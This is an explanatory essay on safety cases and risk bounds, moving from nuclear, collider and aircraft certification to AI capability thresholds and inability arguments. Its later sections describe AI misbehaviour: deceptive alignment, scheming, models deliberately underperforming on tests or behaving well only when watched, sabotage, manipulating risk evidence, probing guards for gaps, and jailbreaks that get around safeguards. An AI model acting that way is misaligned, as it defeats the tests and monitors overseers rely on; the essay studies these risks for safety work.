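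P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

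An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's nineteenth-century estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats its interior. An American bomb test in 1954 released the energy of 15 million tonnes of TNT, not the 4 to 8 million its designers expected, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. A spacecraft was lost at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

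Ord and his colleagues used retractions of scientific papers to estimate the rate of serious error. One statistical estimate is that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

The formula for the shutdown system is a case of this decomposition that assumes the worst outcome whenever the argument fails. If *y* is the calculated risk, *x* is the chance that the argument is unsound, and P(*X* | not *A*) is 1, the right-hand side becomes *y*(1 - *x*) + *x*, or *x* + *y* - *xy*. In the report's example, this gives about one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and the whole difference comes from what the assessor assumes will happen if the argument is wrong.

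One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report calculated. Ord and his colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They accept that their own argument may be flawed, but even a 10% chance that it is right raises the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

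### The collider and the cosmic rays

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Critics feared that such machines might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or "strange matter" that converted ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that a collision might tip empty space into a lower-energy state in which nothing could live.

Physicists could argue that collider collisions were safe without knowing what they would produce. Particles from space, called cosmic rays, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions could destroy a planet or a star, we should see evidence of it in the sky.

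This cosmic-ray argument has needed revision. Debris from a cosmic ray usually flies off at great speed, but debris from a head-on collision in a machine can be slow enough to stay and do damage. A 1999 analysis for an earlier collider near New York therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space, whose slower debris would end up in new stars. If the debris were dangerous, more stars would explode than astronomers observe. The analysis put the risk below about two in a billion per year, but it needed around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

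In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Nobody can live on a destroyed planet, so people would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common in the universe. After allowing for this, they still calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held. But the collider had already been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report.

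The argument about black holes changed more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts that physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams showed that the collider at CERN, the laboratory in Geneva, might. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black holes would evaporate at once. A year later a pioneer of evaporation theory questioned whether they would, and CERN commissioned another study.

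That 2008 study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano has three layers of argument. Several physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate. If they don't, they probably can't lose their electric charge either, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

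*Probing the Improbable* praises this structure because each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. If each had a one in 100 chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, all three would be wrong only one time in a million. But the reasons may be partly related. The same two physicists wrote all three parts, and one worked at CERN while the other was due to visit, so they could have shared a blind spot.

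Ord and his colleagues still wanted more work on the safety case. They supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and that the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if it were flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason yet to set it that low. Their standard seems too demanding. The history of confident claims and retreats is a good reason to doubt any single argument about black holes, but the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars doesn't depend on any theory of evaporation, so it gives a reason to expect no disaster even if that theory is wrong.

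### One in a million for an AI model

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that an AI model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is below one in a million. The formula then supports a claim of only about one in 100, which is 10,000 times higher. To claim even two in a million, the assessor would need 99.9999% confidence, and nobody has a long enough record of judgements to show that they can tell 99.9999% confidence from 99.99%.

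It is tempting to call the method too harsh. Hardly anyone who doubts an AI safety case thinks that a catastrophe would be certain within a year if the case were wrong. The result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Chance of a catastrophe within a year if the argument is wrong | Yearly risk the assessor can claim |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
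| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 90,000 |

Time without an accident also lowers the bound, from one in 100 to about one in 400 after one year and about one in 2,800 after ten, if we treat each year as one demand. But this only works if the model and its uses stay the same, and developers often replace a model within months. The chance that the software is fault-free helps a lot with a simple protection system, but not with these models. Salako and Zhao don't expect even self-driving cars to be fault-free, because the cars rely on imperfect machine learning.

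The bound also rises very little over longer periods, and for ten years it is still only just over one in 100. This is because nearly all of the risk comes from a single doubt about whether the argument is right, and in the worst case the catastrophe happens in the first year. A yearly risk of one in 100 would normally build up to almost 10% over a decade.

There is also a good case that the confidence is too low. An assessor who makes 100 such statements at 99% confidence should expect one of them to be false, which is a lot of doubt when the hazard is a catastrophe. Claiming a smaller probability does not reduce that doubt, so changing "one in a million" to "one in a billion" at the same confidence would hardly lower the bound.

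The method makes a pessimistic assumption about what follows from a mistake, but it is right to count the doubt, and a developer can do something about both. An assessor who thinks one in 100 is too pessimistic has to explain why a wrong argument would probably not lead to disaster. If the assessor can also justify 99.9% confidence that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000, the bound falls about tenfold, to roughly one in 1,000. This weaker claim should rest on a different source of evidence from the stronger one. If the main argument relies on tests showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the weaker claim could rely on limits to what the model can access, which would still work if the tests had missed something.

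## Relying on design rules and development process: aircraft certification

There is no accepted way to calculate the chance that a flight control program contains a mistake nobody has noticed. Aircraft regulators require manufacturers to follow design rules that limit the damage from any one failure, and to put critical software through a long list of prescribed checks. They don't ask manufacturers for the probability of an unnoticed mistake.

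One argument for relying on rules and process is that any probability given for a design mistake would be mostly invented. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, disagree, but report that practitioners they respect hold this view and think such numbers lead people to delude themselves. Another argument is that a designer can work out what to change from a rule that no single sensor may be able to crash the aircraft, but not from a target of one failure per billion hours. An inspector can also check the drawings against the rule.

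### No single failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, sorts failures by their worst effect. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer has to show that every catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which means a chance of about one in a billion (10<sup>-9</sup>) or less per flight hour, and that no single failure can cause it.

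The second requirement is that, whatever the probability, designers assume any one part can fail on any flight, even if its record suggests that it never will. They can leave out a failure only if any knowledgeable person would agree that it wouldn't happen, and they can't use a probability to argue this. The FAA also treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can rule out a common cause by showing that they are independent.

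This rule gives some protection when the calculations are wrong. Suppose a manufacturer believes that a valve fails once in ten billion hours, but the true rate is once in a million. An aircraft that depends on the valve alone has 1,000 times the permitted risk. If the aircraft also has an independent backup that is out of action one time in 10,000, the risk is about one in ten billion per hour, which is within the limit.

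A backup doesn't help if it has already failed unnoticed, like the closed valves at Three Mile Island. Manufacturers must design out hidden failures where they can. Where they can't, they can keep the chance that one is present below about one in 1,000. If a catastrophe needs only one more failure, that failure must then happen no more than about once in a million hours, since 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> is 10<sup>-9</sup>.

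For a few hazards, the FAA doesn't use probability. Evacuations happen in so many different circumstances that it couldn't define scenarios for calculating the risk from faulty escape slides or emergency lights, so it requires particular features and reliability tests instead. It also considers calculating the probability of pilot error infeasible. If pilots can recognise a warning and the response isn't too much work, analysts may assume that they respond correctly.

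### Where one in a billion comes from

While certifying Concorde, British regulators used the accident record of the 1960s to set a limit on how often its systems could cause a severe accident. Severe accidents then happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours.

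That was a limit for the whole aircraft, and adding up the probability of every hazard to check it proved impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

10<sup>-6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour.

Only the first number came from a count of accidents, and the figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was chosen mostly for convenience. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each occurring as often as the limit allows, its systems alone would cause a severe accident once per million hours, as often as all causes together did in the 1960s.

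The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable, but it doesn't treat them as accident-rate goals. A design can still pass if its calculated risk is up to three times the limit, because data on parts are rarely precise. But a result below the limit isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

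These calculations suit parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can count how often similar parts have failed. A software error, by contrast, is a design mistake present in every copy from the first flight. Engineers used to look for design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but a modern flight control system has too many possible states for that.

The FAA instead accepts what it calls development assurance, a planned series of checks meant to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The worse the consequences of an error, the stricter the checks. For software, manufacturers normally follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which has five levels:

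| Worst effect of a failure | Limit on the failure, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 10<sup>-9</sup> | A | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10<sup>-7</sup> | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| Major: possible injuries, much smaller safety margins | 10<sup>-5</sup> | C | 62 | Every statement |
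| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10<sup>-3</sup> | D | 26 | No set amount |
| None | No limit | E | 0 | No set amount |

The objectives include planning, reviews, change control, and a trail from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level A, someone other than the author must do the checks for 30 of the 71 objectives.

The coverage rule for level A requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels, the wheels are spinning and the throttles are at idle. These three conditions have eight combinations, but testers need only four tests: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. A decision with 20 such conditions needs 21 tests instead of about a million. This is a good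 way to find a condition that the programmer forgot or coded wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often the program will fail in flight.

An earlier version of the standard, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, set no limit on the probability of software errors. It explains that a search for a way to set one found no existing method that gave figures trustworthy enough for certification. The calculations behind the 10<sup>-9</sup> figure therefore leave out software errors.

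The link between the levels and the failure-rate limits is weak. The permitted failure rate falls a hundredfold from level B to level A, while the manufacturer must meet two more objectives, with stricter coverage and more independent checking. Nobody has shown that this makes dangerous errors a hundred times rarer. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence of how much such recommended practices help. Even for mathematical proofs about software, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

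### Design-basis accidents and defence in depth

Reactor licensing has close equivalents to both aircraft rules. A design-basis accident is one that the plant must survive however unlikely it is, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. Defence in depth means several layers of protection, so that the others still work if one fails. Radioactive material has to get through the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel reactor vessel and the containment building before it reaches the public. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held after the fuel tubes had failed.

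A design-basis event is supposed to be severe enough that a plant designed to withstand it will also withstand every milder one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of the largest credible tsunami. The plant's safety then depends on how well engineers estimate what is credible. At Fukushima, their estimate was less than half the height of the tsunami that struck.

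### The objection from 1993

In 1993, two papers argued that no available evidence could show a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour for software. Butler and Finelli's estimates of the testing time ran to more than a million years. Littlewood and Strigini described the aviation standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They later recalled that some people called this description a caricature.

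If testing can't show such a rate, the case has to rely on other evidence as well. An engineer who is unsure of the load on a bridge can design it to carry twice the expected load. Software has no comparable safety margin, since a program may handle a million inputs correctly and fail on one that differs from one of them by a single digit. A mathematical proof applies to a written description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. A company's past successes help only a little, because even ten successes in a row leave real doubt about the eleventh attempt. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that several kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one of them, but thought the combined evidence still fell far short of showing the required rate.

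Separate teams can also write several versions of the program, which then vote on the output. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli showed how hard it is to check that failures are independent. If two versions actually failed together once in ten million hours, hundreds of times more often, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of finding no joint failure.

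An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already provided evidence against independence. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using different versions probably makes a system more reliable, but it is very hard to say by how much.

### The record since then

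Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software (check that it meets its requirements). Manufacturers achieved this with fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. This record suggests that Butler and Finelli were wrong about airliners when they warned that major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency" without a major change in how engineers design and check life-critical systems.

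The record is impressive even on rough assumptions. Suppose computerised airliners have flown a billion hours. At the maximum rate British regulators allowed for Concorde's systems, they would have had about 100 severe accidents. If badly verified software caused only a tenth of those, we would expect ten such accidents, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the accidents that did happen to faulty requirements. Someone had misunderstood the aircraft's surroundings, missed a hazard or failed to write a requirement that dealt with it, and programmers then correctly implemented what they were given. Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX.

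Boeing gave the 737 larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing then added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor. On flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

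MCAS did what its specification required. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The ban on single failures covers only those with catastrophic effects, so this classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The failure was in this human judgement, which was made before the strictest checks could apply. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failures and pilot response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

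The line between bad requirements and bad software isn't always clear. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice after one of its three air data units sent false readings, and more than 100 people were injured. The program followed its design, but the design couldn't handle that pattern of readings. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's classification, this would also count as a requirements problem. If a specification is detailed enough, almost any software mistake can count as a mistake in the requirements, which makes the record of verification look better than it otherwise would.

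It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the software standard. Airliners have backup systems and trained pilots who can rescue a flight after a software error, and there is no comparison group of airliners with carelessly written software.

The main claim of the 1993 papers was about what anyone can know before an aircraft enters service, so the record doesn't refute it. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good practice might achieve an extremely low failure rate, but said nobody would know until after a great deal of operation. By 2011 they had seen others use their argument to defend the standard, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate 10<sup>-9</sup>, regulators are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that without probabilities there is no good way to decide which set of practices gives more assurance.

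They also offered a better account of what good practice shows. Developers use reviews, tests and proofs to try to remove every fault, so this work supports a claim that the program has no faults, rather than a claim that it has faults which cause a failure once in a billion hours. This could explain the airliner record. If most critical programs contain no dangerous faults, they will run for a billion hours without an accident, even though nobody could have measured that in advance.

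### Small changes to proven designs

The record also comes mostly from aircraft that resemble their predecessors. For a simple system much like one already in wide use, the FAA may accept engineering judgement and the older system's service history instead of a calculation. Littlewood and Strigini describe how a manufacturer can build up trust by improving one weak part, leaving the new design in service long enough to collect a convincing record, and then improving another.

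This works only if engineers understand how the parts affect each other. Strengthening one beam in a structure can shift the load onto another that can't bear it. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that after a long history of fixes, some large programs stop improving because each repair is as likely to do harm as good. The 737 MAX began as a modest update of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its new engines led Boeing to add software that could cause a crash in a way earlier versions could not.

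Some changes in aviation have been larger. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, put computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, and verification kept its good record after that change. But the A320's function was still fixed and engineers could write it down in advance, and its makers didn't replace its software with something far more capable a few months later.

### AI safety cases that begin with the design

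Feakins and colleagues at the University of York want AI developers to supply more of the kind of evidence that aircraft manufacturers supply. They argue that an engine is safe because of decisions its makers took throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test how an engine handles bird strikes, but that is one step among many. Most AI safety cases, by contrast, argue that a finished model is safe because testers couldn't find anything dangerous in it.

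They sketch an alternative whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. One example hazard is that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly holding others. For each hazard, the argument has separate branches for what the developer does during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence under each.

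The argument about weapons starts with the training data, from which a model learns about dangerous materials. The data are too vast for a developer to remove everything relevant, so the developer also trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named person then has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk and side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

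This improves on testing alone because a reviewer can ask at each step why the developer didn't do more. It would also record decisions that a test of the finished model can't reveal, such as which data the developer left out. Feakins and colleagues fairly object that separate safety cases for each stage of training would hide how the stages affect each other.

The evidence in the sketch is still much weaker than an engine maker's. An engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave before anyone builds it, but a developer who adds a stage of training has to test the model to learn what the training did. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures also come from tests, so they share the weaknesses of testing. The successive layers also mostly act on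 the same model, so a model that had learned to hide its aims might defeat several at once.

Ibrahim Habli, one of the York authors, had helped set out a broader approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The approach considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, combines social and technical evidence, and builds on established safety practice. It treats the AI model as part of a larger system with a particular use, as aircraft regulators treat software. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because whether a program is safe depends on what it controls.

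### Is there design evidence for a trained network?

At level A, an engineer can point to the lines of code that meet a requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and no group of them corresponds to a requirement such as "do not help with weapons". The program that runs the network is short and mostly does arithmetic, so a single question can exercise nearly all of it. Coverage tests therefore don't show whether the model's answers are safe.

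Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a network do, and a full explanation would be the nearest thing to design evidence. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby thought even a detailed understanding of how a trained model works was difficult to reach. Without one, assessors have to test the model from the outside, for example with random inputs or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which Bloomfield and Rushby think gives very little confidence. Such tests may catch a model doing something wrong, but they can't show in advance that it won't.

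Bloomfield and Rushby suggest avoiding the problem by surrounding a component that engineers can't fully check with others that they can, which they call guards. A guard works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Suppose an AI model chooses the settings for a chemical plant. Engineers may not know how it chooses, but they can write a small program that rejects any pressure setting above a safe limit, and put that program through every level A check. Reactor protection systems already work like this. They monitor a few temperatures, pressures and flows, and don't need a detailed model of the core.

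The earlier rule for a simple backup gives a rough estimate of the benefit. If the model proposes a dangerous setting one time in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the guard has any flaw, the chance that a dangerous setting gets through is at most one in 100,000. The rule assumes that a flaw in the guard doesn't make dangerous proposals more likely. This assumption is reasonable for a model that makes ordinary mistakes, but not for one that searches for gaps in its guard.

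A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to guard. No simple threshold, like a pressure limit, separates a helpful answer about viruses from a dangerous one, so developers often use another AI model to judge, and that model is as hard to check as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby compare relying on further training of the model for protection to leaving a fox in charge of the henhouse. They add that the developer of a general model doesn't know where others will use it, so it can't do a proper hazard analysis or list the worst events the model must withstand. A company that builds the model into one product can do both, and may be able to limit what the model controls enough for a simple guard to be sufficient.

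## Arguing that an AI model lacks the capability to cause the harm

A chemical works that stores no chlorine can't poison its neighbours with chlorine, and showing this doesn't require a leak rate. An inability argument applies the same reasoning to AI. It is the argument that a system is safe because it cannot do what the harm would require. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues and Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming both rely on this kind of argument.

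If the argument works, it removes the need for most of the numbers that are hard to estimate with other methods. An assessor who knows that a model can't help anyone break into a computer doesn't have to count criminals, guess how often they will try, or know what the model is inclined to do. A model with harmful aims is harmless if it has no means of pursuing them. Developers can also test for an ability before release, within days and without hurting anyone.

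If a model is acting alone, showing that it lacks one essential ability may be enough to rule out the harm. If taking over a company's network requires nine steps and the model always fails at one of them, the attack fails, so testers can focus on whichever step is easiest to test. Misuse is harder to rule out because a person can supply what the model lacks. A hacker who already knows how to spread through a network may need help only with getting in. The developer therefore has to show that the model adds little at any of the steps that now hold people back.

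### How developers set a threshold

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an inability argument no longer holds. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm, then determining the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that nine of the twelve developers with published safety policies used capability thresholds.

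These are the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in three of the policies. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and the Anthropic entries come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Developer and level | What the model could do | What the developer plans at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, tighter security |
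| Anthropic, new weapons | Let a well-funded team manage without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out all the engineering without people | Safeguards during development as well |
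| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm, on a severe scale | Measures to reduce the risk |

A claim about how much a model "helps" someone cause harm needs a baseline. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is set relative to a world with only the AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Fixing the baseline matters because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could find little added help each time, even if the total increase was large.

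Developers then use several tests to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

Anthropic has loosened the link between a threshold and its safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest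 protections would set the pace.

In the current version of Anthropic's policy, crossing a threshold mostly calls for "a strong argument" that the harm won't happen. Anthropic presents this as a recommendation for the whole industry that it can't promise to follow alone. It also says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This requirement is closer to a safety case than the old scheme was, since the developer has to argue for an outcome and can't just install a fixed list of safeguards, but it is also much less binding.

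### A template for ruling out cyberattacks

In 2024 Arthur Goemans, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and AISI published *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*, which sets out an inability argument for hacking. The top claim is that a model's hacking abilities do not pose an unacceptable risk. The developer lists the scenarios in which the model could cause serious harm and chooses proxy tasks for each one. It then decides how testers will run the tasks and uses the results to argue that the model isn't capable enough for any of the scenarios.

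Suppose, as an invented example, that the worry is someone with no hacking skills using a model to shut down a town's water supply. The argument needs four inferences, and each has its own defeater, meaning a specific reason why it might be wrong:

| Inference | In the example | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The list of scenarios is complete | Any serious attack with the model's help would resemble this one or another on the list | A missed scenario |
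| The proxy tasks stand for the scenario | A model that could help shut down the water supply could also break into a practice network | An unrepresentative task |
| The scores show the model's full ability | The model broke into 2 of 40 practice networks, and nobody could get it to do better | Weak testing |
| A score below the set level rules the scenario out for as long as the case is in force | Below 10 of 40, the model adds nothing that matters, and it will stay below 10 | Later improvements |

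Hacking has no single physical event, like fuel melting in a reactor, from which an analyst can work back to every possible cause. Even a developer that knows its own model well can miss a scenario. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a model speeding up research substantially without automating all of it.

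A failed proxy task rules out an attack only if the task is no harder than the attack in any way that matters. Otherwise a model could fail the task and still carry out the attack. Competition puzzles are a doubtful choice because their designers make them difficult on purpose, while real companies leave old software unpatched and reuse passwords. A puzzle that is too easy is less of a problem, because the error harms nobody. A model that isn't dangerous may pass it, and the developer then loses an argument it could have made.

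Testers can also fail to draw out everything the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of many attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Even a model that fails a task 50 times in a row could have a success rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 5% and the attempts were independent, an attacker who ran the model 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. One success can be enough for hackers, because they can usually tell which attempt worked. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

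The last inference is partly a forecast, because users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools after release. The developer therefore needs a margin between the test score and the danger level. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company later admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that it couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its techniques.

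If an assessor gives each of the four inferences a 95% chance of holding, assuming that the earlier ones hold, their confidence in the conclusion is 81%. Better testing could raise that to 86% at most, because it improves only the third inference. By the cautious formula for upper bounds, even 86% confidence would support a risk figure no lower than 14%. That is far too pessimistic as an estimate of the danger, but it shows how much the argument depends on judgements that cannot be settled by testing.

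### When developers could no longer rule it out

Developers have more often had to give up this argument because their models got better at the tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3, against helping users with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold for these protections, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex.

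These were sensible decisions, since the burden of proof is on the developer.

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research gradually became harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". Under the policy then in force, a model above the threshold needed a full case addressing the risks of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 that same day.

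Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on more subjective evidence, a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey was little help in judging the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field of research supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

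By June, even METR's own tests weren't hard enough to put an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. However, it sometimes misread detailed instructions and chose poor measures of success in open-ended research. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The results were consistent with the model being roughly on the existing trend, and a little information from Anthropic supported that view.

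In September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5.1: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests itself. This changes the argument, because a failed test is direct evidence that a model can't do something, whereas a model's place on a trend line is evidence only if the trend still holds. It is awkward to assume that it does when the question is whether AI has started to speed up AI research, since a speed-up could break the trend.

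### From "cannot" to "is prevented" or "would not"

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of causing the harm, it has to argue that something would prevent the harm or that the model would not try to cause it. For misuse, Anthropic's policy calls for evidence that users can't easily get around the safeguards with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Testers therefore have to attack the safeguards, and how well their results predict real attacks depends on how their skill and persistence compare with those of real attackers.

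If a developer relies on filters to make a capable model safe, it also has to stop anyone stealing the model, because a thief can run the copy without the filters. The safety case therefore has to cover computer security, and the developer can't rely on such filters for a model that anyone can download. Theft doesn't create this danger if the model can't design a weapon, because a stolen copy can't design one either.

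Safeguards can also break without anyone noticing, so they need maintenance that an inability does not. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards: access controls, filters that work during a conversation, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response to newly found jailbreaks. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, the company's August 2026 risk report disclosed a filter gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The aviation limit for hidden failures, about one in 1,000, would allow roughly nine hours of undetected failure a year. A gap in a filter is less serious than a complete outage, but eleven months is still very long by that standard.

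Under Anthropic's policy, the safety case for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative can be simple and rely heavily on what the model can't do while the risk is only just plausible. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the case will probably also need limits on the model's access, review of the code it writes, monitoring, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive or sabotage.

In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic put the risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Such a case can still argue from inability, but with a narrower claim. A developer that can't show that a model is unable to commit sabotage may be able to show that the model couldn't do so unnoticed. The policy treats unnoticed sabotage as the main danger because people can usually reverse sabotage that they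 catch.

Evidence about a model's inclinations is harder to trust than evidence about its abilities. A model that behaves well because it expects to be watched can produce the same test results as one that shares its developer's aims. Anthropic adds that once AI can automate research, AI systems may have done much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, so it wants a safety case at that point to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence.

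### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has two alternative conditions. A model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It meets the second if Anthropic would "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years otherwise would. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9, so the doubled pace is an 81-fold gain in one year.

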